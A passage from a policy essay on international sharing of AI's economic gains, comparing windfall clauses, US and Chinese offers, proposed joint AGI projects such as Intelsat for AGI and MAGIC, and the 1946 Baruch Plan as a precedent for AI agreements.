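| Nothing | 3,000 | 4.61 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2,997 | 4.60 | 73 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 2,970 | 4.60 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 4.50 | 370 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 3.91 | 1,570 | 3.11 |
| 96% | 123 | 1.41 | 2,947 | 3.74 |

If one unit is a trillion dollars, which is roughly right for today's world, then 10% comes to about $38,000 a year for every foreigner. Even with complete equality, the winner's citizens would be four times as rich as before.

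With logarithmic welfare, giving up 10% of its output lowers a country's welfare by the same 0.11 whether that output is 30 or 3,000, so a rich country doesn't feel the loss any less. The gift helps the others more after the boom because it is larger. Before the boom, 10% would have been 3 units and would have raised the others from 70 to 73, whereas afterwards it is 300 units.

The same example shows how a vector field works. Suppose the government gives away whatever amount maximizes total welfare, but counts a foreigner's welfare for less than a citizen's. The second and third columns show how much it should give away before and after the boom.

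| Weight of one foreigner relative to one citizen | At an output of 30 | At an output of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One hundredth | 0% | 17% |
| One tenth | 2% | 70% |
| Equal | 87% | 96% |

A nationalist who gives a foreigner one hundredth the weight of a citizen should give other countries nothing today, but about a sixth of national output after an AI-driven economic boom. A cosmopolitan would also give more after the boom, but the increase would be much smaller. Only someone who gives foreigners no weight would not give more.

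The case for insurance is easier to see with two rival countries. Suppose that each has an output of 30, that the winner's will grow to 3,000 while the loser's stays at 30, and that they agree beforehand that the winner will pay the loser 10% of its output. The payment lowers the winner's welfare by 0.11 and raises the loser's by 2.40, because the loser's output grows elevenfold. A purely selfish country should sign if its chance of winning is below about 96%. So a government could be fairly sure of winning and still want the agreement, as long as it trusted its rival to pay.

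That is a good argument for a bargain between America and China, but a poor one for sharing with Malawi. Everybody knows Malawi isn't going to win, so its promise to share would be worth nothing to the United States. Most other countries also know they won't win, so they are no longer behind a veil of ignorance. The case for including them has to rest on the risk they bear, or on how little it would cost a very rich country to help them.

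### What the example leaves out

Some of the assumptions make sharing look too easy, such as that all the money reaches the people it is meant for and that the winner produces just as much however much it gives away. The logarithm may also be the wrong measure of how much people gain from wealth in a future with new things to buy. *Superintelligence 28* mentions Bostrom's concern that returns to wealth may fall more slowly if money can buy extra years of life instead of entertainment that nobody has time for. A billionaire who could live another century for another billion dollars would still have a lot to gain from more money. Other assumptions may make sharing look more necessary than it is, since the rest of the world would probably grow richer by trading with the winner.

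The record of foreign aid is also discouraging. In 1970, when rich countries gave an average of about a third of 1% of national income in aid, the United Nations set them a target of 0.7%. By 2024 they were several times richer in total but still gave about a third of 1%, and only four donors met the target. If governments had behaved like the one in the second table, this growth should have led them to give a larger share of their income, unless the people they were helping had caught up. This suggests that generosity abroad depends more on politics than on what a country can afford, though a hundredfold boom could still have an effect.

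More basically, the example measures welfare only by how much each country has, which leaves out power, because power depends on how much a country has compared with others. The winner produces 30% of world output at the start and 98% after the boom. If it gives away 10% of its output, it still has 88% of the world's. It would have to give away about 49% to bring its share down to half, and 69% to return to 30%. The winner could therefore make everyone else five times richer by giving away a tenth of its output, and still be powerful enough to do much as it liked with them.

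A yearly gift might even add to that power. A government that paid for most of its hospitals with American money would hesitate to vote against America at the United Nations. Pettit's point about the kind slave owner applies here too, because the recipients would depend on the giver's continued goodwill.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that power also has diminishing returns. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They conclude that a good arrangement would guarantee everyone some power or some inalienable rights. Power probably does have diminishing returns for most people, but those who reach high office may be less easily satisfied. Unlike money, power over other people can't grow for everyone at once. If America gives Kenya the ability to refuse its demands, for example, America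 loses some of its power over Kenya.

Status is similar. A country that had become five times richer might still feel humiliated next to one that had become 90 times richer. Voters and governments often act on such feelings, even if some people would dismiss them as envy. Xi's speech drew on one such feeling. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told CNA that Beijing was determined not to repeat China's experience of earlier industrial revolutions, when it fell behind and suffered for it.

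### A promise from companies

At present companies would earn the profits, so one proposal starts with them. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that a firm could promise to share any profits above some very high level, such as $1 trillion a year. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out a version. The company's obligation depends on its profits as a share of world output and rises in steps, like an income tax:

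| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

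The promise is cheap to make because such profits are unlikely and far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning them, and discounted the future at roughly 10% a year. The expected cost was about $650 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A rate of exactly 10% would make it nearer $1 billion, so the estimate is quite sensitive to the discount rate.

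The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to justify legally. American directors must act in their company's interest, but judges assess a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which the company had been valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. Paying him that much as a salary in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds that, by shrinking the prize, the clause would give companies less reason to cut corners on safety.

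Many people would rather have elected governments tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this may be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority. A clause could also send the money abroad, whereas governments normally spend tax revenue at home. O'Keefe and colleagues worry more that a company would avoid paying, through clever accounting or by breaking its word.

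The clause would legally bind only a company that signed it, not the company's government. If the state took over the laboratory before the profits arrived, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect, the beneficiaries might hold a contract with a company that had no profits to share.

### What governments could share, and what they have offered

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI paper by Clare, Manning, Dennis and others, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. It divides these efforts into sharing resources, access and profits. Some advocates want economic growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to have more control over their own technology. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter paper on the same three approaches, also considers whether sharing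 could make governments more willing to cooperate on AI rules.

These aims favour different choices. Chips, data and training help a country build its own industry, and the giver can't easily take them back. They also spread the ability to build dangerous systems, which is why Washington restricts the chips. Access to a finished model is safer to give and easier to withdraw, but many people in low-income countries couldn't use it because they aren't online. CNA cites an estimate that 23% of people in those countries were online in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income ones. Money is the most flexible, since a country can spend it on electricity or schools if it needs those more than AI, but money alone doesn't give people the skills to build or run the technology. The GovAI work sets out options that no government has to adopt.

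The main American scheme is an AI export programme, which Trump set up in July 2025 with an order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government selects some proposals and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A friendly country may get a good data centre sooner and on better terms this way, but it is buying a product rather than receiving a share of the gains, and most of the profit goes to the sellers. The order places duties on American agencies but, like nearly all presidential orders, gives nobody a right to enforce them, so a buyer has only the protections in its contract. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the Commerce Department, which runs the programme, could cut off foreign customers.

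China's offer is more openly about sharing. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, centres for cooperation with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The warnings could save many lives at little cost. The course offer is modest, at about seven places a year for each member of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries. Xi made these political promises in a speech, and nobody could enforce them in court. According to The Daily Jagran, he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

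The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the members, who include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the six countries that Washington put under its new chip licensing rule in November. WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to help members build skills, match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and support the United Nations. None of these priorities requires members to provide a fixed amount of money or computing power. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will give its members a real voice or mainly spread Chinese standards.

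Beijing has an interest in this, as Washington does in its exports. Chen told CNA that people who train on Chinese models are likely to keep using them. Wong said Chinese AI products and infrastructure cost a quarter to a fifth of the American price or less, so for many governments the choice is practical rather than ideological. China could cancel a training programme but can't take back a published model, so the open models may be the most valuable part of the offer, although nobody is obliged to publish more of them.

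### Would the winner keep its promise?

A reader in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion thought that everyone would support the common good principle before superintelligence existed, but that whoever gained the lead would be unlikely to share, especially with competitors and enemies. This objection is serious because a promise to share matters most once whoever made it has become too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

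OpenAI's history supports the reader, on a smaller scale. When it began to take outside investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it became a more ordinary company with no cap. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares, which are worth a great deal. But OpenAI removed the cap, which mattered only if the company became enormously successful, once that looked possible and before any investor had reached the limit.

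An early declaration that the ocean floor belonged to everyone did not settle who would get its minerals. In 1970, before anyone could mine it, the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind, and no country voted against it. A 1982 treaty required mining companies to share their technology, and the United States refused to sign. Other governments dropped that requirement in 1994, partly to bring the Americans in, but the United States still hasn't joined. In 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine in international waters.

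The winner might cheat even though it would have little reason to, since a gift of 10% would lower its welfare by only 0.11. The aid target suggests that governments don't usually keep their promises to foreigners, even when those promises require little sacrifice.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group, compared an agreement not to capture the benefits of superintelligence to the taboo on using nuclear weapons. It classed such an agreement as a "mutual restraint" good, the economist Scott Barrett's term for something countries provide by holding back. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against a country that had none. AI Impacts argued that a similar taboo might form around keeping superintelligence for one country, if governments understood the danger well enough. The comparison is imperfect because a country with a decisive advantage might risk only its reputation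 by breaking the taboo, while a nuclear state also has to fear the reaction of other nuclear states.

It is safer to share the benefits before one country's lead becomes decisive, because nobody can take back a published model, an engineer's training or a power station in Nairobi. Countries could also hold shares in a common enterprise, though a winner could refuse to honour them. Outsiders also have the most bargaining power now, while the leading countries still need their minerals, machines and markets. Malawi has little bargaining power by itself and would need richer countries to bargain on its behalf or let it join them.

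O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to start paying small amounts well before profits become enormous, to show that they intend to keep their word and to test whether the system works. Under their scale, payments would begin when a company's annual profits reached 0.1% of world output. That is now a little over $100 billion, about what a few of the most profitable companies already earn. A company with profits of $200 billion would owe less than $1 billion. A government could start in the same way, by paying a small fixed share of its AI tax revenue into a fund that other countries helped to run. If it stopped paying, those countries would find out while they could still respond.

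## What would a jointly owned AI project look like?

A country that owned part of the leading AI project would depend less on the winner's generosity. It would receive profits as an owner, and it might also get a vote on what the project did, or a way to stop it. The value of this stake would depend on the terms, which differ considerably between proposals.

William MacAskill wants nine governments to found an organisation he calls Intelsat for AGI, which he describes, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving the work to companies and letting foreigners buy shares in them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one laboratory for the whole world and a ban on the same work anywhere else.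 The name "CERN for AI" is used for several different plans.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nine founding countries, plus countries and very large companies that buy in | Anyone who buys shares | Any country that signs the treaty |
| Who pays | Members, according to their stakes | Mostly private investors | Member states |
| Who votes | Member countries, by stake, with 52% for the United States | Shareholders, with extra votes for some kinds of share | Not specified |
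| Who holds the weights | The founders, each with one encrypted part | The company | One heavily guarded site |
| What outsiders get | Some profit and limited access, if they train no frontier models | Whatever the company sells them | Export controls on AI chips |

### The first Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States was far enough ahead in the early 1960s to build the network alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have been a poor way to do that.

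In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the satellite network with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to build it. Members put in capital and got satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technical information.

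Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network, judged by its telephone traffic. The United States counted its long domestic calls too, such as those to Hawaii, and started with 60.1%. Its share could never fall below 50.5%. The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If 60 days passed without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, so the Europeans could not block them forever.

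The satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American control partly because everyone had promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of an important technology when it doesn't have to. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a communications satellite could not help its owner overpower the other members. In 1964 everyone also expected the American lead to shrink, which made a later negotiation attractive to the Europeans. By contrast, the host of an AGI project might get stronger every month, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that it might then be less willing to give up control. But America's allies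 have more to bargain with now, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips, whereas it needed hardly any foreign technology for its satellites.

### MacAskill's plan

The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which is more important to that supply than any of them, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

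Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the organisation approved and could check that the model would not learn to automate AI research. The organisation would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts that because the project would gain a lead long enough to stop and start as needed.

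The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half according to population.

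Every country that contributed more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the project raised that much, a board seat would cost over $10 billion, roughly what Malawi's economy produces in a year. Malawi could still get about 0.04% of the project for free, assuming that nearly every country qualified. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, Malawi's share would be around $390 million, or $18 per person. The United States, which would have paid for its share, would get about $1,500 per person.

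Countries in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving foreigners real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. The United States would run everything else from day to day, which should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to sink into bureaucracy. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

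- which company builds the AI
- what limits to put on the document that sets the AI's values, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model, publish its weights or hand the rights to a private company
- which countries to keep out, and which outsiders are in good standing
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it

### What a small shareholder could block

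Suppose Brazil buys 2% of the project. It gets a seat on the board, a share of the profits and the right to buy the best chips. To keep the sums simple, also suppose every share outside the United States belongs to a country with a vote.

Brazil can't affect ordinary decisions, because the United States has a majority by itself. Under the draft treaty, these decisions seem to include the project's budget and whether Brazil may train a large model of its own, since neither is on the list of exceptions.

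A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, so it needs another 14.7 percentage points, or about 31% of everyone else's votes. In 1964 it needed almost exactly the same proportion. If Brazil and its allies have more than a third of the votes, they can stop the project from publishing a model's weights, changing the AI's loyalties or declaring Bolivia in bad standing.

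But the nine founders have 67 points and all other countries have at most 33. If every country outside the founding group voted no, including Brazil, China and India, they would fall a third of a point short of blocking a motion unless a founder joined them. Brazil also can't make the project pause training or release a medicine if the United States votes against it.

MacAskill's summary protects the other founders better than his draft treaty does. In the summary, a major decision also needs approval from six of the nine founders, so any four can block it. The draft treaty leaves this condition out. The omission could matter because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them. If only voting shares counted, the United States could then amend the treaty alone. It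 could also do so on the first day, before any of the 23 points were sold. The 1964 agreement avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones.

MacAskill says he is sure many of his specifics are wrong, but these would be easy to fix. The plan's more basic limits are deliberate. It gives poor countries a legal claim to some of the profits, and a letter from one official would not be enough to cut off their access to a model. It does much less to ensure that people consent to the risk. The founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, and one of them makes most of the decisions. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of the world, but thinks the realistic alternative is for one country to decide everything.

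### Buying shares instead

Bostrom thinks the world already has something close to his preferred system. Companies build the most advanced AI, foreigners can own shares in several of them, and governments regulate them. He wants governments to encourage foreign investment and make the companies harder to seize, and he warns against nationalisation because it would move the world away from this system. His model can work with several companies or with one favoured company, which he calls AGI Corp.

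AGI Corp might be an ordinary American corporation that sold shares around the world, including to governments that the US government considers rivals. A single country might be limited to 20%. Shares could carry, for example, one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes.

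These classes could separate profit from control almost completely. If the public owned 1,000 shares with one vote each and the founders owned two shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have two-thirds of the votes and 0.2% of the profits. Bostrom says his numbers are only for illustration and that both votes and profits should ideally be spread widely. Still, a foreign government that wanted influence would need to check the voting rights in the company's charter before buying shares.

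He argues that share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, even though rich people own most shares. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Global share ownership probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are a small part of humanity.

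This is a useful answer to people who want to nationalise AI in the name of equality. But a coefficient of 0.91 is still extremely unequal, and it doesn't indicate whether the people with nothing live in the United States or abroad. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Governments would also tax some of the profits, although most of the company tax would go to the host country. Other countries might therefore prefer a project modelled on Intelsat, whose profits need not pass through the American tax system first.

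Shareholders would have little protection against the host government's laws. If a French pension fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, French hospitals would still have lost access to Fable, because the order came from the Commerce Department, not the company. Bostrom accepts that the host could block products, restrict exports or stop development. His model therefore partly answers the complaint that foreigners would get none of the wealth, since those with savings could own shares, but it leaves foreigners about as exposed to American power as they are now.

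### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC is much more restrictive. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban anyone else from training AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and members would check that the others enforced the ban. The laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth and cut off from the internet. It would perhaps be in Singapore, which has good relations with both America and China. Its scientists would work in separate groups, face prison if they revealed secrets, and promise not to do similar work after they left.

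The laboratory would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable systems. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems that search for medical treatments. More general AI would come later, and members would share the economic gains fairly, though Hausenloy and colleagues don't say by what formula.

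In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, a thousand times lower than the one in MacAskill's draft treaty, and expected to lower it further as algorithms improved. Dozens of models have since passed that limit, and anyone can download some of them, so a ban could now prevent new training but not recall existing models. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledged that a central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

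Of these designs, MAGIC most directly addresses the concerns of people who never agreed to the risk, because it puts safety ahead of speed and lets every country join. But it would leave everybody dependent on whoever ran the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust what those few told them. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, says that the project would have democratic oversight and that world leaders and AI experts would decide when an innovation is safe. A country that disagreed with those leaders would need to know how to outvote or replace them, especially if the first AGI project could become a world government by default, as Forethought fears.

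### The several CERNs

The real CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954. Its member states pay roughly according to national income and have one vote each. It does no military work and makes its results public. Publishing results would make little sense for a laboratory trying to protect AGI from theft.

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually means a way for Europe to catch up. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for Europe to have enough computing power to build its own frontier models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the think tank estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) provides a blueprint for the institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites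 a July 2024 news report that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had backed a €100 billion version.

According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want something closer to the original, a single independent research centre with long-term public support. They worry that others will dilute or repackage the idea. Bostrom uses the same name for an international project to build AGI, which might belong to Western allies or to the whole world.

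A European laboratory would give France the second supplier its president wanted after the June order. It would do little for Kenya, and if it worked, it would add another competitor to the race.

### Is one project better than several?

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both depend on merging the Western projects into one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that such a merger would probably do more harm than good.

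The strongest argument for a merger is that it would end the race between American companies, though regulation could slow that race without one. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. Pooling computing power might give America a longer lead over China and more time to pause. But China might pool its own in response, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop halfway.

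The effect on theft is unclear too. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights to a spy, so the chance that at least one loses them is 27%. A single project would be safer if good security kept its risk at 15%, but not if it attracted so many attacks that the risk rose to 30%.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good AI cheaply or lose customers, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the president, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover that somebody had given the AI a secret loyalty. Its founders could write rules against this, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power. If the AI had a serious design flaw, the West would also have no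 independently built frontier system to fall back on.

They list several things that could change their minds, including evidence that governments can secure one project but not several, and evidence that regulation can't restrain competing companies. They don't think rising costs make a merger inevitable. If training AGI costs $1 trillion and brings in $3 trillion, two projects can each pay for their own training and still make money.

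MacAskill disagrees less than he seems to. He is most confident that an international project would be better than a purely American government one, and less sure that it would be better than well-regulated companies. He has also become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks that an intelligence explosion may be milder and that ordinary commercial pressure may make AI safe.

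In one compromise, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would keep most commercial competition, though the central project would still have the best model first.

### Delay, spies and China

Intelsat's founders took two years to reach an interim agreement after Congress passed its law, even though Washington was in a hurry. The American lead over China in AI is six to nine months, so a joint AGI project would not be of much use if it took as long to negotiate. Joint engineering can also be slow after the treaty is signed. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that Hausenloy and colleagues use as a precedent, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to produce their first plasma about ten years later.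 They now plan to begin research in 2034.

MacAskill proposes negotiating with a few allies first, settling for temporary rules, and having a detailed plan ready in case a shock suddenly makes governments willing to agree. He thinks agreement is much more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't. Bostrom says investors can buy shares now, and a treaty can follow if one ever becomes possible.

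More partners also mean more people who could steal the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from 1942 to 1946, even though it had about 130,000 people at its peak. It kept the secret from the American public, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the bomb's design to Moscow. Bostrom doubts that a civilian project could keep spies out if its staff came from all over the world and perhaps had diplomatic protection. MacAskill's choice of founders reduces this danger, since five of them have shared secrets for decades, but a smaller group gives fewer countries control.

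China is the hardest country to include. It could join MacAskill's project as an ordinary member, but it would have to stop training frontier models and would get no part of the encrypted weights. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale, it could not block decisions the founders agreed on, such as declaring another country in bad standing and cutting off its AI trade. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this while its companies were only months behind. If it refused, it would face a richer and more united opponent, and might have more reason to race or to sabotage the project.

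MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he assumes Washington would refuse to include it. Bostrom would let China buy shares and votes, which might slightly reduce China's urgency, but he does not expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects at present. China's membership matters more to MAGIC than to the other designs, because MAGIC's ban would fail if a country with advanced laboratories stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues hope America and China might sponsor MAGIC together, but they set aside the question of how to persuade them.

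### Could the host take it over?

Under MacAskill's proposal, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A president who decided that AGI was too important to share could send soldiers to them, so he proposes two technical defences.

The first is to divide the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them. Mathematicians have known how to do this with a secret key since the 1970s. They choose a random curve of the fifth degree that crosses the vertical axis at the key, then give each founder a different point on it. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. With only five points, every possible key remains equally likely. But a model can't run while it is locked. Once the founders unlock it, the computers running it hold usable weights, and whoever controls those computers might copy them.

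The second defence is a kill switch in every data centre, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If any one leader could trigger it alone, New Zealand could shut down the only frontier project in the West, which is far more power than its vote gives it. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Bostrom would have countries regularly send coded messages that keep the machines running. If nine countries sent messages and the machines needed at least four, any six countries could stop the machines by staying silent, but five could not.

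A switch of this kind is useful only before the host has copied the weights or disconnected the switch. The other countries would have to act early, perhaps on suspicion alone, and would shut down their own investment as well, so they might hesitate for too long.

Bostrom relies more on shareholders' financial interests. If influential Americans owned shares in AGI Corp, they would oppose a government seizure because they would lose money too. Mining companies do the same in countries with unreliable courts by bringing in prominent local families as investors. This should work fairly well against a president who wanted to take the whole company, but less well against one who took only the foreigners' shares. If foreigners owned 40% and the government cancelled their shares, each American share would be worth about two-thirds more.

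## Could an agreement between states prevent a one-country outcome?

States could keep their AI projects separate and still stop one of them from dominating the rest by agreeing on limits to what anyone builds. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up.

### The Baruch Plan

The offer began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. They thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants across several countries so no country would have most of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States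 would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, ending with the bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. In June 1946 Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had made the plan tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto.

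Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the order of the steps mattered so much because the survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States went on making bombs. Washington could then have withdrawn after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

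Baruch argued most about the veto, but it mattered less. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help.

Inspections were a harder problem. Stalin did not want foreigners looking around the Soviet Union, and inspectors could have helped American bombers find targets there. Some American generals and writers called for such bombing in the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side leaves the other exposed. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both countries in 1946.

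In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

American officials also saw little need to compromise, because they expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But government science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

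The episode is still slightly encouraging. Within a year of Hiroshima, a plan that would normally have seemed naive was official American policy, and influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Fear of the new weapon and memories of a terrible war made this possible, but much of the support disappeared once the plan required concessions.

### How AI differs from the bomb

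Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it around the world. By 1946 the world had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security, while there is no known point at which better AI would stop being an advantage.

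*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts the Baruch Plan's failure with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced their first agreements in 1972. By then, each superpower had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, so it could accept a cap without feeling exposed. A country that stopped improving its AI would feel much less safe if it suspected that its rival was still improving its own.

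The two sides are more evenly matched now than in 1946, which makes fair terms easier to write. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the United States and the Soviet Union might have found a symmetrical bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. China is only months behind the United States in AI, so both countries would have an advanced programme to stop and secrets to protect. But Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest between close rivals, so an agreement would also be harder to keep.

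### What an agreement would need

An agreement needs a limit that each side can measure. A ban on superintelligence can't be checked directly, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. Most proposals instead limit the number of operations developers may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, combined such a limit with ideas from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats computing power as a stand-in for the dangerous development that governments really want to limit, because the science of AI safety is not yet good enough to define such development directly.

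The other countries must also find a violation early enough to do something about it. If a cheater needs a time B to gain a decisive lead, the others need a time D to discover the project and a time R to stop it, then the agreement works only if

D + R < B

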